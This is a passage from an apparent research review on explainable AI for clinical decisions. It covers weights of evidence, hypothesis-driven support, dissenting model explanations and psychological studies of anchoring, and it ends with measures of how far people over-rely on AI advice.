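The two findings have a combined weight of +1.10, which favours an embolism, but the patient probably doesn't have one because the starting probability was only 20 per cent. A doctor who saw the weights without the prior odds could easily conclude that an embolism was likely. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, therefore display the prior log-odds separately, and point out that most explanation methods mix them with the weights.

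People may ignore prior probabilities even when they can see them. Seven of the ten machine-learning practitioners who tried the researchers' tool struggled with priors in the tutorial. Most ignored the priors or used them incorrectly, though they could still answer later questions in which priors mattered. Some also confused a negative weight with a negative input value.

To compare a diagnosis with one rival instead of all the alternatives, the software replaces P(finding | not hypothesis) with P(finding | rival). The weights and the prior log-odds then add up to the log of the ratio of the two diagnoses' probabilities, which in a softmax model is the difference between their raw scores. The weights therefore divide up the same difference as a difference attribution, with the prior log-odds as the baseline. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues show that weights of evidence are equivalent to standard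 attributions for some simple classifiers, such as logistic regression. In general the individual numbers differ, because an attribution depends on how the output responds to a feature, while a weight depends on how common the feature is under each hypothesis.

### Findings that overlap

The simple sum assumes that the findings are independent once we know whether the hypothesis is true. Among patients with an embolism, a cough must be equally common in those with and without a swollen leg, and the same must hold among patients without an embolism.

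Real findings often break this assumption. Suppose a finger sensor and a blood test both show low oxygen, and each result on its own is three times as common with an embolism as without one. Adding both weights raises the probability of an embolism from 20 to 69 per cent. But the two instruments measure nearly the same thing, so the second reading adds very little. If the second reading is only 1.1 times as common with an embolism once the first is known, the probability should rise to only 45 per cent.

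Alvarez-Melis and colleagues deal with this by computing each weight given the findings already counted. For the second finding, the weight is

log [ P(second | first, hypothesis) / P(second | first, not hypothesis) ]

The total is then correct however the findings depend on each other, but each finding's share changes with the order. Whichever oxygen reading comes first gets nearly all the credit. Shapley values avoid this by averaging over every order, whereas Alvarez-Melis and colleagues use a single order, chosen at random or based on known dependencies or the size of the weights. A doctor who sees a tiny weight beside the blood test might wrongly think the test is uninformative.

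The software can also treat related features, such as all the oxygen measurements, as a group with one weight. This shortens the list and avoids splitting the credit within the group. But someone has to choose how to group the features, and different groupings produce different explanations.

Getting the probabilities in the first place is harder. Most classifiers output the probability of a diagnosis given the findings, but the weights require the probability of the findings given the diagnosis. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues estimate this with a second model, which they fit using the classifier's predictions rather than the true diagnoses so that the weights describe the classifier. Where they can't estimate how the features depend on each other, they treat the features as independent. This approximation, called naive Bayes, brings back the double counting. In the longer version of *From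 Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, they add that such probabilities are difficult to estimate for complex data such as images.

When there are many possible diagnoses, the method explains the prediction in steps, because a weight for flu against a hundred thousand other diseases would mean little. The display might first show why a viral disease fits better than a bacterial one, and then why flu fits better than other viral diseases. If there are no natural categories, the software looks for a subset of roughly half the remaining diagnoses that the evidence clearly favours over the rest. Each step keeps the model's prediction and discards some of the alternatives, so the reader is shown many alternatives, but only to explain why the prediction fits better.

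### Miller's case against recommending first

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, objects to AI support that recommends an option and then explains it. He imagines two friends with excellent judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do and then explains why. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you evidence for and against that option and any alternative you suggest, but rarely offers an opinion. Miller calls Bluster's approach recommendation-driven support and Prudence's hypothesis-driven support, or evaluative AI.

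In hypothesis-driven support, the user starts with the case itself, such as a photograph of a skin lesion and some details about the patient. The tool may then narrow down the options, for example by highlighting every diagnosis whose probability is close to the highest, without showing the probabilities. The user picks a diagnosis to examine, and the tool shows the evidence for and against it. The user can then examine other diagnoses or compare any two before deciding.

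Miller's mock-up for skin lesions lists seven possible diagnoses and highlights three. If the user selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the mock-up shows that the lesion's location, colour, scarring and bleeding support that diagnosis, while its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it.

Miller argues that recommending an answer and then defending it fails, for several reasons. Experiments suggest that many people don't engage with explanations, and a recommendation can make them fixate on one option. It also changes what they are trying to explain. For example, a doctor who needs to work out what caused a lesion ends up working out why the system predicted melanoma.

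Miller thinks that contrastive explanations have the same fault when they start from a recommendation. They give evidence for the recommended answer and against the others, so they work as persuasion. The criticism is fair for a display that leaves out findings against the recommendation, but it applies less to a complete difference attribution. In the earlier pneumonia example, the -1.4 for leg swelling is evidence against the model's leading diagnosis. He accepts contrasts if the user can compare any two options and see evidence on both sides.

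Some systems delay the recommendation or make people decide for themselves before they see it. In Miller's view, this only postpones the recommendation, and any evidence that follows still concerns just the machine's answer.

Miller does not see an early guess as a problem in itself. He cites a 2003 study of trainee anaesthetists by J. W. Rudolph, in which those who fixated on their first idea did badly, but those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. The best decisions came from trainees who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, argued that quick thinking interferes with good reasoning. If Miller is right, strong evidence against a doctor's favoured diagnosis may help her more than a long list of alternatives.

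Miller acknowledges that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too. Hypothesis-driven support also takes more effort, so he recommends it for infrequent decisions with fairly high stakes, where people have time to explore. This may exclude much of emergency medicine. Another risk is that a doctor will examine only her own first guess. To reduce this risk, Miller suggests that the tool prompt her to consider the most likely alternatives when its assessment strongly conflicts with her choice.

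### Building it for tables and images

Le, Miller and colleagues, in *Towards the New XAI* (2024), built hypothesis-driven support for tabular data. The task was to judge whether a house would sell for a low, medium or high price from six features, such as its age, location and quality of construction. They used records of 1,920 houses, with equal numbers in each price class, and trained a classifier on 80 per cent of them.

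For each price class, the classifier fits a bell curve to each feature. For a feature such as age, the height of the curve shows how typical a house's age is of that class. The weight of the house's age for "high price" is the logarithm of the ratio between the height of the high-price curve at that age and the corresponding figure for all the other houses. The user sees the weights of all six features for every price class, but not the classifier's prediction.

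Le and colleagues add up the six weights to get a total for each class, assuming that the features are independent. With three classes, independence within each class doesn't fully justify adding the weights. Among houses that are not medium-priced, good construction and a good location tend to occur together, because both are common in expensive houses and rare in cheap ones. Treating them as separate evidence makes "medium" look better supported than it is. The totals are therefore approximate, and the class with the highest total may not be the most probable.

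They also suggest that users adjust each weight according to how important they think the feature is. For example, dense hair in a skin photograph may have a large weight, but a doctor who knows it is irrelevant can ignore it. This gives her some protection when the model relies on misleading cues, but it also lets a doctor who has anchored on a diagnosis dismiss the evidence against it.

A single pixel has no useful weight of evidence, so images require larger units. *Visual Evaluative AI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) uses visual concepts like those in Huang and colleagues' classifier. It extracts the concepts from the internal features of a standard image network and replaces the network's final classification layer with one that computes each concept's weight of evidence.

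One version of their skin cancer tool finds concepts without labels. The user sees where each concept appears in her image, along with five training images that contain the same pattern, but she has to work out what a concept such as "Feature 3" represents. Another version has 12 named concepts, such as "irregular streaks". The researchers trained it on 50 images with and 50 images without each concept. Named concepts are easier to discuss with a colleague, but this version can't show evidence outside the list.

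The user uploads a magnified photograph of the skin, selects one of seven diagnoses, and sees how much each concept counts for or against it. On 140 test images, the new versions classified about as well as the original networks. For the most accurate of the three networks, the F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, was 80.3 in the original version, 80.6 with unlabelled concepts and 79.5 with named ones. The researchers left an evaluation by skin specialists to future work.

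### Evidence as a network of arguments

In these tools, the only connections are direct links between findings and hypotheses. In *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) propose a richer structure based on computational argumentation, the study of how to evaluate conflicting arguments by formal rules. This is a position paper, and they have not tested a system.

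Their proposal represents each piece of evidence and hypothesis as a node in a network, with links that mark support or attack. Each node and link has a weight between 0 and 1. A formula updates each node's strength according to that of its supporters and attackers, and the system ranks the hypotheses by their final strength. In their example, symptoms support or attack diagnoses, which in turn support or attack treatments. If every node starts at 0.5 and every link has a weight of 1, antivirals and antibiotics tie at 0.40, and a bronchodilator, which opens the airways, gets 0.31.

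In this structure, one hypothesis can count as evidence for another, as when a diagnosis supports a treatment. Evidence can also count against other evidence. For example, a report of a faulty sensor could cast doubt on a low-oxygen reading without bearing directly on any diagnosis. A doctor can change a weight she disagrees with or add her own argument, then see how the ranking changes.

Yin and colleagues set out principles that any ranking should satisfy. For instance, more supporting evidence should never lower a hypothesis's rank, and two hypotheses with the same evidence and initial weights should rank equally. Several existing formulas satisfy both principles, but it is unclear whether they also keep the ranking stable when the weights change slightly.

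The drawback of this flexibility is that a strength of 0.40 is not a probability, so, unlike a weight of evidence, it cannot be checked against how often patients turn out to have a disease. Yin and colleagues also assume that someone has built the network correctly, and they describe building it as a core bottleneck in practice.

The ranking may also anchor users because it puts one option first, even though it is presented as the system's preferences and leaves the decision to the user. Miller himself warned in 2023 that showing probabilities might make people fixate on the most likely option, just as a recommendation does.

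### Errors that every column shares

When the evidence about every option comes from the same model, an error in the model can affect all of it. Suppose a hospital tested for embolism only when a patient had a swollen leg. It would have missed embolisms in patients with normal legs, and a model trained on its records would learn that a normal leg almost rules out an embolism. If a patient with a normal leg did have an embolism, the model's explanation would show strong evidence against the correct diagnosis. A doctor who carefully read the evidence for and against every option might become more confident in a wrong diagnosis.

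In Le and colleagues' housing study, one house belonged in the high price class, but all the evidence for "medium" was positive and there was strong evidence against "high". Every participant who saw the evidence for all three classes chose "medium".

*Dissenting Explanations* (Reingold, Shen and Talati, 2023) gets the opposing argument from a second model. It compares the user to a judge, who should hear arguments from both sides. If two models disagree on the same case, the second model's reasons are a dissenting explanation of the first model's answer. The two models should be similarly accurate, since the reasons of a much worse model would deserve little attention.

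The task was to distinguish genuine reviews of Chicago hotels from fakes written by people who had seen only the hotel's name and website. The first model was right 87 per cent of the time. The second, a small neural network trained on the same data, was right 79 per cent of the time and disagreed with the first on 10 per cent of the test reviews. For those reviews, users saw the first model's answer and the words that supported it, then the same from the second model. In an experiment, people followed wrong advice less often with this display than when the words for and against an answer both came from the first model.

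Two accurate models seldom give different answers. If there are only two possible answers, one model must be wrong whenever they differ, so the rate at which they differ cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. Two models that are each right 95 per cent of the time will differ on at most 10 per cent of cases.

Reingold and colleagues therefore tried to train models that disagree more. One method penalises the second model for giving the same answers as the first, and another gives extra weight to examples the first model got wrong. At the strongest settings, disagreement rose from about 9 per cent to 15–17 per cent, but accuracy fell to 81–83 per cent.

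Across the settings, the second model corrected only 28 to 40 per cent of the first model's mistakes. For the rest, both models gave the same wrong answer, so the user would have seen no disagreement. When the models disagreed, though, it was a useful warning. Reingold and colleagues' figures for one second model, trained without pressure to disagree, imply that the first model was wrong in about 55 per cent of disagreements, compared with 12 per cent of all test reviews.

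The researchers can also force a dissent on a particular case. With a neural network, they keep training on that case, labelled with the opposite answer, until the prediction flips. This worked for roughly 80 per cent of the test reviews, while accuracy on the whole test set stayed near 88 per cent. But if nearly every case has a dissent, having one is no longer evidence that the first model is wrong, because a dissent can be forced against a correct answer as readily as against a wrong one.

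Neither kind of dissent removes errors that come from the data. A second model trained on the same hospital's records would probably also learn that patients with normal legs don't have clots.

### Cases written by language models

A language model can write an argument for any option without a second classifier. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) describes an experiment in which ChatGPT wrote one text supporting a factual claim and another refuting it. Readers saw the two side by side and decided which was right. Seeing both texts reduced over-reliance compared with a single explanation, but did not make readers significantly more accurate than passages retrieved by a search did. Sometimes ChatGPT gave the same verdict in both texts, even though the researchers had prompted it for opposite ones.

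These texts are produced differently from weights of evidence. A weight's sign and size follow from the probabilities, so a finding that counts against embolism gets a negative weight. A prompt to argue for embolism fixes the conclusion before the language model has produced any reasons. The model may then write a fluent case from real findings, exaggerations or invented facts, even if the diagnosis is clearly wrong. The text need not match the computation that a classifier, or the language model itself, would use to judge how likely embolism is.

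Readers therefore can't infer from a persuasive text that the evidence is strong. Two texts of similar length and confidence can also make a question look unsettled when nearly all the evidence is on one side. Weights of evidence would show the imbalance, at least if the model's probabilities were roughly right.

The text can be connected more closely to a decision. In *Prompting Contrastive Explanations for Commonsense Reasoning Tasks* (2021), a language model writes a text that contrasts the possible answers to a question, and the system uses that text to choose an answer. When the researchers tested this connection by swapping the fact and the foil in the text, the model often relied on the contrast in the expected way. The text can still be false, which may lead the system to a wrong answer.

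A safer design might compute the weights first and then have a language model put them into words, much as Buçinca and colleagues' system did with the differences between two choices. The weights would determine which findings support each diagnosis, and a doctor could check the text against the weights.

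## What psychology predicts about showing people alternatives

Psychologists have proposed several explanations for anchoring, and these lead to different predictions about whether contrasting attributions will reduce it.

### Three accounts of anchoring

In Tversky and Kahneman's account of anchoring, called insufficient adjustment, people adjust away from the anchor but stop too soon. A doctor might do this by going down a ranked list and stopping at the first diagnosis that seems acceptable. In that case, columns for other diagnoses will help only if they make that diagnosis look unacceptable or if she reads far enough to reach them. Changing which diagnosis comes first should matter more than adding evidence further down.

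Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, explain anchoring by selective accessibility. When people are asked whether the average German car costs more or less than 40,000 marks, they test the possibility that it costs exactly that, and so they think of facts that fit, such as the price of a Mercedes. These facts are still in mind when they make their own estimate, so the estimate ends up close to the anchor. *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect* cites supporting evidence that people were quicker to recognise words associated with luxury cars after comparing the average car price with a high anchor.

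This account is the most favourable to contrasting attributions. If a suggestion of heart failure anchors a doctor by bringing evidence of heart failure to mind, showing evidence of an embolism should help counter the anchor. The account also implies that a one-sided explanation will strengthen the anchor, because it supplies more of the evidence the doctor is already thinking about.

According to a third account, resource-rational adjustment, it can be sensible to stop adjusting early because thinking takes time and effort. Suppose a doctor believes there is a 4 per cent chance that heart failure is the wrong diagnosis, and that if it is wrong, ten more minutes of thought would reveal the mistake half the time. Those ten minutes give her a 2 per cent chance of correcting an error. They are worth spending if she could be missing a fatal clot, but perhaps not if six other patients are waiting.

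A doctor would be more likely to consider alternatives if a display let her do so in thirty seconds. On this view, contrasting attributions work by making alternatives easier to consider, so a short list of differences might do better than a full table. Doctors will also, understandably, tend to skip the extra columns if the system has nearly always been right.

Rewarding people for accuracy did not reduce anchoring in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, or in a later one that Mussweiler and colleagues cite, though it should have if people stop early to save effort. Warning people which way the anchor would pull them didn't reduce it either, so a banner on the doctor's screen about anchoring would probably achieve little. Mussweiler and colleagues also mention an experiment in which people anchored less when they expected others to evaluate their answers. People could work out the right answer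 in that task if they tried, whereas in most anchoring experiments they can't. The resource-rational account would predict roughly this, since effort is worth making only when it improves the answer.

More than one account of anchoring may be right. Some psychologists think people adjust from values they came up with themselves, while selective accessibility applies to values someone else supplies. If so, selective accessibility would describe a doctor reading an AI recommendation, and adjustment would describe a doctor revising her own first guess.

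### Arguing against the anchor

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) argued in *Considering the opposite* that several biases come from failing to think of possibilities that conflict with one's current beliefs. In two experiments with 150 participants, they studied how people judge new evidence on social issues and how people test their impressions of someone's personality. They prompted participants to consider the opposite through direct instructions or through materials that made the opposite possibility more salient. In both experiments, considering the opposite reduced bias more than an instruction to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

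Those experiments concerned existing beliefs and impressions, but Mussweiler and colleagues tested the same remedy on anchoring. An experimenter took a ten-year-old Opel Kadett to 60 mechanics and car dealers and asked whether a dent was worth repairing, given the car's value. He told some of them he thought the car should sell for about 2,800 marks, and others 5,000 marks, and asked whether that was too high or too low. He then asked for their own estimates. Before giving them, half the experts had to give arguments against the price he had named.

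| | No arguments | Arguments against the anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor of 5,000 marks | 3,563 | 3,130 |
| Anchor of 2,800 marks | 2,520 | 2,783 |
| Gap | 1,043 | 347 |

The experts had the car in front of them and had worked in the trade for more than five years, yet the anchor moved their average estimate by over 1,000 marks. Asking them to argue against the anchor removed two-thirds of this effect. That is a large reduction for one extra question, though each average comes from only 15 people.

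The experts' own arguments may not explain the whole effect. The experimenter asked for them by saying that a friend of his thought the price was too high (or too low), and hearing this second opinion may also have influenced the experts. That would help designers, because an interface can easily supply a dissenting opinion but cannot so easily make a doctor think of reasons.

In a second experiment, the researchers told 31 students that the anchors, 20 and 80 per cent, came from a device like a wheel of fortune. The students estimated the chance that Chancellor Kohl would win the next German election and the chance that Oskar Lafontaine would be the opposition's candidate. Some first listed three arguments that each event would happen, some listed three against it, and the rest listed none.

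The arguments moved the estimates in the direction argued, but they did not clearly shrink the effect of the anchor. The gap between estimates after high and low anchors was 0.76 standard deviations with no arguments, 0.77 with arguments for the event and 0.41 with arguments against it. These gaps did not differ significantly, but the experiment had so few students that it could easily have missed a real difference.

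Arguing against the anchor more than cancelled its effect. Students who saw 80 per cent and argued against the event gave lower estimates than students who saw 20 per cent and argued for it.

If AI explanations work in the same way, evidence for an embolism will push a doctor towards embolism whether or not she has anchored on heart failure. This will improve her judgement if the anchor had pulled her too far, but may otherwise make it worse. Mussweiler and colleagues acknowledge that people may correct for an influence that does not exist.

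A single argument against an anchor may be enough to counter it. Mussweiler and colleagues describe an experiment by Chapman and Johnson in which people compared the chance of a Republican winning the next presidential election with the last two digits of their social security number. Giving one reason against the anchor eliminated its effect. The effect remained significant when people gave one reason that agreed with the anchor or no reason at all.

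### Explaining another outcome

Reasons can also create a bias. When people explain how an outcome might come about, they come to think it more likely, even if they know it is hypothetical. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) describes an experiment in which people read psychiatric patients' case histories and explained in writing why a patient might later do something, such as commit suicide. They then thought the patient was more likely to do it. A one-sided AI explanation could have a similar effect, though people would only read it, not write it themselves.

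Hirt and Markman tested whether explaining a second outcome would undo the bias. They gave 307 students information about two firefighters that supported no particular answer, then asked how a taste for risk relates to success in the job. On a scale from 1 (highly negative relationship) to 13 (highly positive), students who explained nothing averaged 8.2. Those who explained why the relationship might be negative averaged 5.9, and those who explained why it might be positive averaged 10.1. Students who explained two different relationships averaged between 8.2 and 8.9, whichever two they explained.

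Explaining why risk-taking might be unrelated to success corrected the bias about as well as explaining why it might lead to failure, so the second explanation did not have to be the opposite of the first. These students were as confident in their answers as the others, so they were not simply confused.

A second experiment, with 548 students, raises a problem for selective accessibility. The students read about two football teams, Norwood and Medway, and some explained why Medway might win convincingly. Of the facts these students recalled that favoured one of the teams, 71 per cent favoured Medway, compared with 62 per cent among students who explained nothing. Other students explained both a convincing Medway win and a narrow one. Their recall favoured Medway almost as much, at 69 per cent, but their predictions no longer differed significantly from those of students who explained nothing.

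So people's judgements became more balanced even though the evidence they could recall did not. Hirt and Markman argue that producing a second explanation makes people realise the outcome is less predictable than they thought, which leads them to imagine further possibilities. The bias here came from an explanation rather than a number, so the result does not refute selective accessibility as an account of anchoring. But it suggests that bringing evidence for both sides to a doctor's mind may not be the only or most important way to help her.

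#### Plausible and implausible alternatives

The third experiment tested which alternatives work. During the 1993 baseball season, 115 fans read about the seven teams in one division, and most of them then explained how the Montreal Expos might finish first. Some also explained how another team might.

| Teams explained | Estimated chance that the Expos finish first |
|---|---|
| None | 46% |
| Expos only | 69% |
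| Expos and St. Louis Cardinals | 45% |
| Expos and Chicago Cubs | 51% |
| Expos and a team of the fan's choice | 45% |
| Expos and Florida Marlins | 64% |

The Marlins were in their first season, and new teams usually do badly. Explaining how the Marlins might win did not significantly reduce the bias. The less likely fans thought the alternative team was to win, the more they continued to favour the Expos.

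Explaining a plausible rival also seemed to make people consider other teams. Fans who explained a rival did not rank it significantly higher, but they predicted a better finish for the Philadelphia Phillies, averaging about 2.0, compared with 3.2 among fans who explained only the Expos. The Phillies were leading the division at the time, so they were an obvious alternative for knowledgeable fans. Similarly, a doctor who has considered one rival diagnosis might think of another that is not on the screen, but only if she knows enough to come up with one.

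These results make the choice of foil more important for contrasting attributions. If the model gives embolism a probability of 6 per cent and lists weak evidence for it, the doctor may glance at that column, find it unconvincing and return to heart failure. This is harmless if embolism is in fact unlikely, but if the model is wrong, the case shown for the correct diagnosis is too weak to reduce anchoring.

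In all these experiments, a second explanation brought people back to roughly where they would have been if they had explained nothing. Contrasting attributions might likewise undo the extra persuasion of a one-sided explanation and still work no better than a recommendation with no explanation. An experiment that compares them only with one-sided explanations could not detect this.

### One explanation after another, or two together

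Hirt and Markman's participants explained one outcome and then another, whereas columns on a screen usually appear together. *Sequential and simultaneous multiple explanation* (Litchfield and Fan, 2007) compared explaining in sequence with explaining at the same time. Students read about a fast-food chain whose employees kept stealing food and said what they thought was happening. Some gave one explanation, while others gave one, imagined that it was wrong and gave another. The rest developed two good explanations at the same time. The first experiment had 204 students. The second had 219, who also received the chain's meal policy, an accounting statement and a floor plan.

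In both experiments, students who produced two explanations were less willing to act without more information. The effects were small, with standardised values of -0.16 and -0.26. Producing two explanations also led students to ask a wider range of questions, but only in the first experiment. Litchfield and Fan suggest that a detailed second explanation gave students more to ask about, but that having two good explanations may also have made them feel they already knew enough.

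Students who developed both explanations at the same time were more confident in the second one than students who developed them one after the other, and no less confident in the first. Developing them at the same time might help people consider an alternative fairly. But in the first experiment, the students who did this also wanted to ask fewer questions.

A doctor who has seen columns of evidence for three diagnoses may likewise feel that she has considered the alternatives enough and order fewer tests, which would go against the clinical advice behind the 2019 proposal. Litchfield and Fan did not measure whether two explanations led to better final judgements, so it is unclear whether the loss of curiosity matters in practice.

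### When considering alternatives backfires

Asking for more alternatives can make people less open to them. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, studied hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was after learning how it turned out. They asked people to list either two or ten ways an event might have turned out differently. People who listed two showed no significant hindsight bias. Listing ten felt difficult and increased the bias, presumably because people took the difficulty as a sign that there were few alternatives.

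Two related papers support this interpretation. In *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, people listed 4 or 12 thoughts about how a football game or the 2000 US presidential election might have turned out differently. Listing 12 increased hindsight bias, unless people blamed the difficulty on their own lack of knowledge. *Accessibility experiences and the hindsight bias* reports a similar increase among people who contracted their brow muscles while they considered other outcomes. If contracting the brow is enough to increase the bias, the feeling of difficulty must matter apart from how many thoughts people produce.

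People in these experiments already knew how the events had turned out, so the results may not carry over to an undecided diagnosis. If they do, asking a junior doctor to list six other causes of breathlessness might make her surer of heart failure. An interface that lists the causes for her avoids this problem, but if she struggles to find a convincing case for embolism in a crowded table, she may conclude that there isn't one. With either design, one or two alternatives seem safer than ten.

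A contrast can also narrow what people notice. Vasilyeva and Lombrozo (2020), in *The surprising consequences of engaging in contrastive explanation*, note that "Why did Alex eat the cake?" can mean why Alex and not somebody else, or why the cake and not another food. In their study of 340 adults, people could predict outcomes best by noticing more than one kind of pattern, but committing to one contrast made them less likely to discover the other patterns.

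This finding counts against difference attributions more than multi-outcome ones. A doctor who asks why the model prefers heart failure to embolism will look for evidence that distinguishes the two, and may miss a fever that points to pneumonia. Separate columns for all three diagnoses don't commit her to a single contrast. However, the effect could be weaker in diagnosis, because Vasilyeva and Lombrozo's participants were looking for patterns, while a doctor is judging one patient.

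### Producing an alternative or reading one

In most of these experiments, people did some of the work of naming an alternative and finding reasons for it. An interface that shows multi-outcome attributions would do both for them.

The evidence is mixed on whether people need to name the alternative themselves. In the baseball experiment, fans who explained a team they had chosen were no less biased than fans told to explain the Cardinals. This suggests that a system can safely pick the alternative, as long as it is plausible. But Hirt and Markman also cite a 1994 study by Koehler in which people who came up with their own hypotheses considered more alternatives, and were less overconfident, than people who evaluated the researcher's list.

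There is less evidence about giving people reasons, because participants nearly always wrote their own. The closest thing to a contrasting attribution is probably the material Lord and colleagues used to make the opposite possibility more salient. It reduced bias in judgments about social issues and personality, but they didn't test it on anchoring.

Theory does not settle whether doctors should be given the evidence or produce it themselves, either. Under selective accessibility, the source should make no difference as long as the evidence is in the doctor's mind when she decides. The resource-rational account suggests that supplying the evidence should work better, since reading takes less effort than thinking. Hirt and Markman's account suggests the opposite. They think people judge how likely an outcome is partly by how easily they can construct a story that leads to it, and a doctor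 who reads a finished list of attributions does not construct a story.

If anchoring falls because people produce the reasons themselves, contrasting attributions will have little effect on their own. A better design would name a plausible rival, ask the doctor for one reason in its favour, and only then show the model's evidence. This would take time with every patient, and doctors might start typing the first thing that comes to mind. In Miller's hypothesis-driven support, the user picks the hypothesis but the tool supplies the evidence, which takes less effort but would provide only part of the benefit.

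If seeing alternative diagnoses is enough to reduce anchoring, the original proposal could work much as Wang and colleagues described it. The important choices would then be which diagnoses to show and whether to show them before the doctor makes up her mind. But seeing alternatives would also raise doubts about correct recommendations, which a good system makes in most consultations.

A fairly simple experiment could distinguish between the two possibilities. Every doctor would see the same recommendations, some of them wrong, and the same rival diagnosis for each patient. One group would read the model's evidence for the rival, another would write their own reasons for it, and a third would see only its name. If the readers rejected wrong advice as often as the writers, and more often than the third group, doctors would not need to write their own reasons.

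## How anchoring on AI advice is measured

Following advice is anchoring only when people follow it more than it warrants. Most measures record only how much people follow the AI, so researchers also need a way to determine how much they should.

### Agreement with the AI

The simplest measure is the share of decisions that match the AI's answer. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, give a theoretical reason for using it. In their model, a person choosing between two options combines her own reading of the evidence, the AI's answer and her prior belief:

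final odds = (evidence ratio)^α × (advice ratio)^β × (prior odds)^γ

The evidence ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is under the first option than under the second, and the advice ratio is the same comparison for the AI's answer. For an unbiased person, all three exponents equal 1. A person anchors on the AI if β is greater than 1 and shows confirmation bias if γ is greater than 1.

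Suppose heart failure and embolism are equally common, and a system that is right 80 per cent of the time suggests heart failure. The advice ratio is 0.8 / 0.2, or 4. If the doctor's own reading favours embolism by 6 to 1, the odds of heart failure are 4/6 and she should reject the advice. With β at 2, the advice ratio is squared and the odds become 16/6, so an anchored doctor accepts it. But if her own reading favours embolism by only 3 to 1, she accepts the advice whether β is 1 or 2, and her agreement doesn't show whether she is anchored.

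Rastogi and colleagues reason that agreement rises with β and therefore measures anchoring, if people have some reason to choose differently. But agreement also rises when the advice is better or the person knows less. It can be high even when the advice had no effect, because the person and the AI may have reached the same answer separately. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* makes a similar criticism of agreement, a measure used in 8 of the 22 studies it reviewed.

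Rastogi and colleagues used agreement to test whether extra time reduces anchoring, as the resource-rational account predicts. In their first experiment, 47 people recruited online saw an AI's predictions of whether students would pass or fail a class, and made their own. They had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each student. In 8 of the 36 cases, the researchers had reversed a correct AI prediction. People rejected 48 per cent of these reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67 per cent when they had 25. In the other cases, they rejected about 10 per cent however long they had. The effect of time was only just statistically significant.

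In the second experiment, 479 participants could see three useful facts about each student that the AI lacked, such as weekly study hours. The table gives participants' accuracy when the AI was wrong and had low confidence in its answer.

| Group | Seconds for these cases | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| No AI advice | 25 | 61.8% |
| Advice, same time for every case | 18 | 36.4% |
| Advice, time set at random | 10 or 25 | 36.2% |
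| Advice, more time when the AI was unsure | 25 | 37.5% |
| The same, with the AI's confidence shown | 25 | 43.8% |

Wrong advice clearly pulled people away from correct answers they would otherwise have given. Extra time alone made almost no difference here, which weakens the first result. People did better when they had extra time and also saw that the AI was unsure. Rastogi and colleagues note that they can't separate the effect of seeing the AI's confidence from the effect of extra time, because no group saw the confidence without the extra time.

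### Following good advice is not a bias

Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, objects to calling this behaviour anchoring, working from the 2022 journal version of the paper. The researchers told participants that the AI was 85 per cent accurate and chose training cases that matched this figure, but in the main part of the first experiment only 58 per cent of the AI's displayed answers were right. Collins argues that people who trusted the stated figure were using the information they had, and that a decision can get worse without being biased.

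Rastogi and colleagues' model supports him. An accuracy of 85 per cent gives an advice ratio of about 5.7, while 58 per cent gives 1.4. Someone who believed the researchers and weighed the advice perfectly (β equal to 1) would have accepted much wrong advice.

Collins also notes that the advice helped people when the AI was right, and that the groups that rejected wrong advice more often also tended to reject correct advice more often. Average accuracy over all cases was between 61.0 and 61.9 per cent in every group, including the one without advice.

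Following AI advice can be sensible even when it produces errors. An example is a task with two options where a person is right 60 per cent of the time, an AI is right 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 48% | 12% |
| Person wrong | 32% | 8% |

In every 100 cases, the person and the AI disagree in 44, and the AI is right in 32 of those (about 73 per cent). If the person can't tell which disagreements she is right about, she will be most accurate if she always follows the AI, which makes her right 80 per cent of the time. But she would then abandon every correct answer that the AI contradicts, so she would get the worst possible score on a measure of overreliance.

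Now suppose a new display makes her keep her own answer in half of the disagreements, chosen at random. She abandons half as many correct answers, but her accuracy falls to 70 per cent. Rejecting advice improves her accuracy only if she rejects wrong advice at more than 2.7 times the rate at which she rejects right advice (32 divided by 12). A doctor might manage this if she knows when her own evidence is strong or can see something the AI can't.

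Collins also suspects that people usually give AI advice too little weight. He cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people and AI together usually did worse than the better of the two alone. This supports him only when the AI is the better of the two, because a worse joint result then suggests that people ignored good advice. When the person is better, it suggests that they followed bad advice. His criticism of the label still seems right.

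### Correct answers abandoned for wrong advice

A negative consultation occurs when a person starts with the right answer, sees wrong advice and switches to it. This is more informative than agreement because it requires a change of mind. Rosbach and colleagues counted 38 negative consultations among the 560 estimates that pathologists made with AI support, the rate of about 7 per cent mentioned earlier. In another 29 cases, the AI's advice led an expert to correct a mistake.

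The 7 per cent understates how persuasive the wrong advice was, because the 560 estimates include all those where the AI was right or the expert had started out wrong. If experts started right and received wrong advice in, say, 100 cases, they gave way in 38 per cent of them. A measure called relative self-reliance uses this smaller denominator:

relative self-reliance = correct first answers kept / correct first answers that met wrong advice

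In the invented case, this measure would be 0.62. Its counterpart, relative AI reliance, is the share of wrong first answers that people correct after receiving right advice. Reporting both makes it harder to mistake general stubbornness for good judgement.

Rosbach and colleagues' count also depends on a cut-off of 25 per cent tumour cells, which they used because one kind of genetic test needs at least that proportion. They treated an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of the cut-off as the true value. A change from 26 to 24 per cent could therefore count as a negative consultation, even though a much larger change from 30 to 70 per cent could not.

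No group repeated the task without AI after the two-week break. Some experts would probably have crossed the cut-off without seeing AI advice, since people rarely give exactly the same estimate twice. So the 7 per cent may include ordinary inconsistency as well as the AI's influence.

### Weight of advice

For numerical answers, researchers can measure how far a person moves towards the advice:

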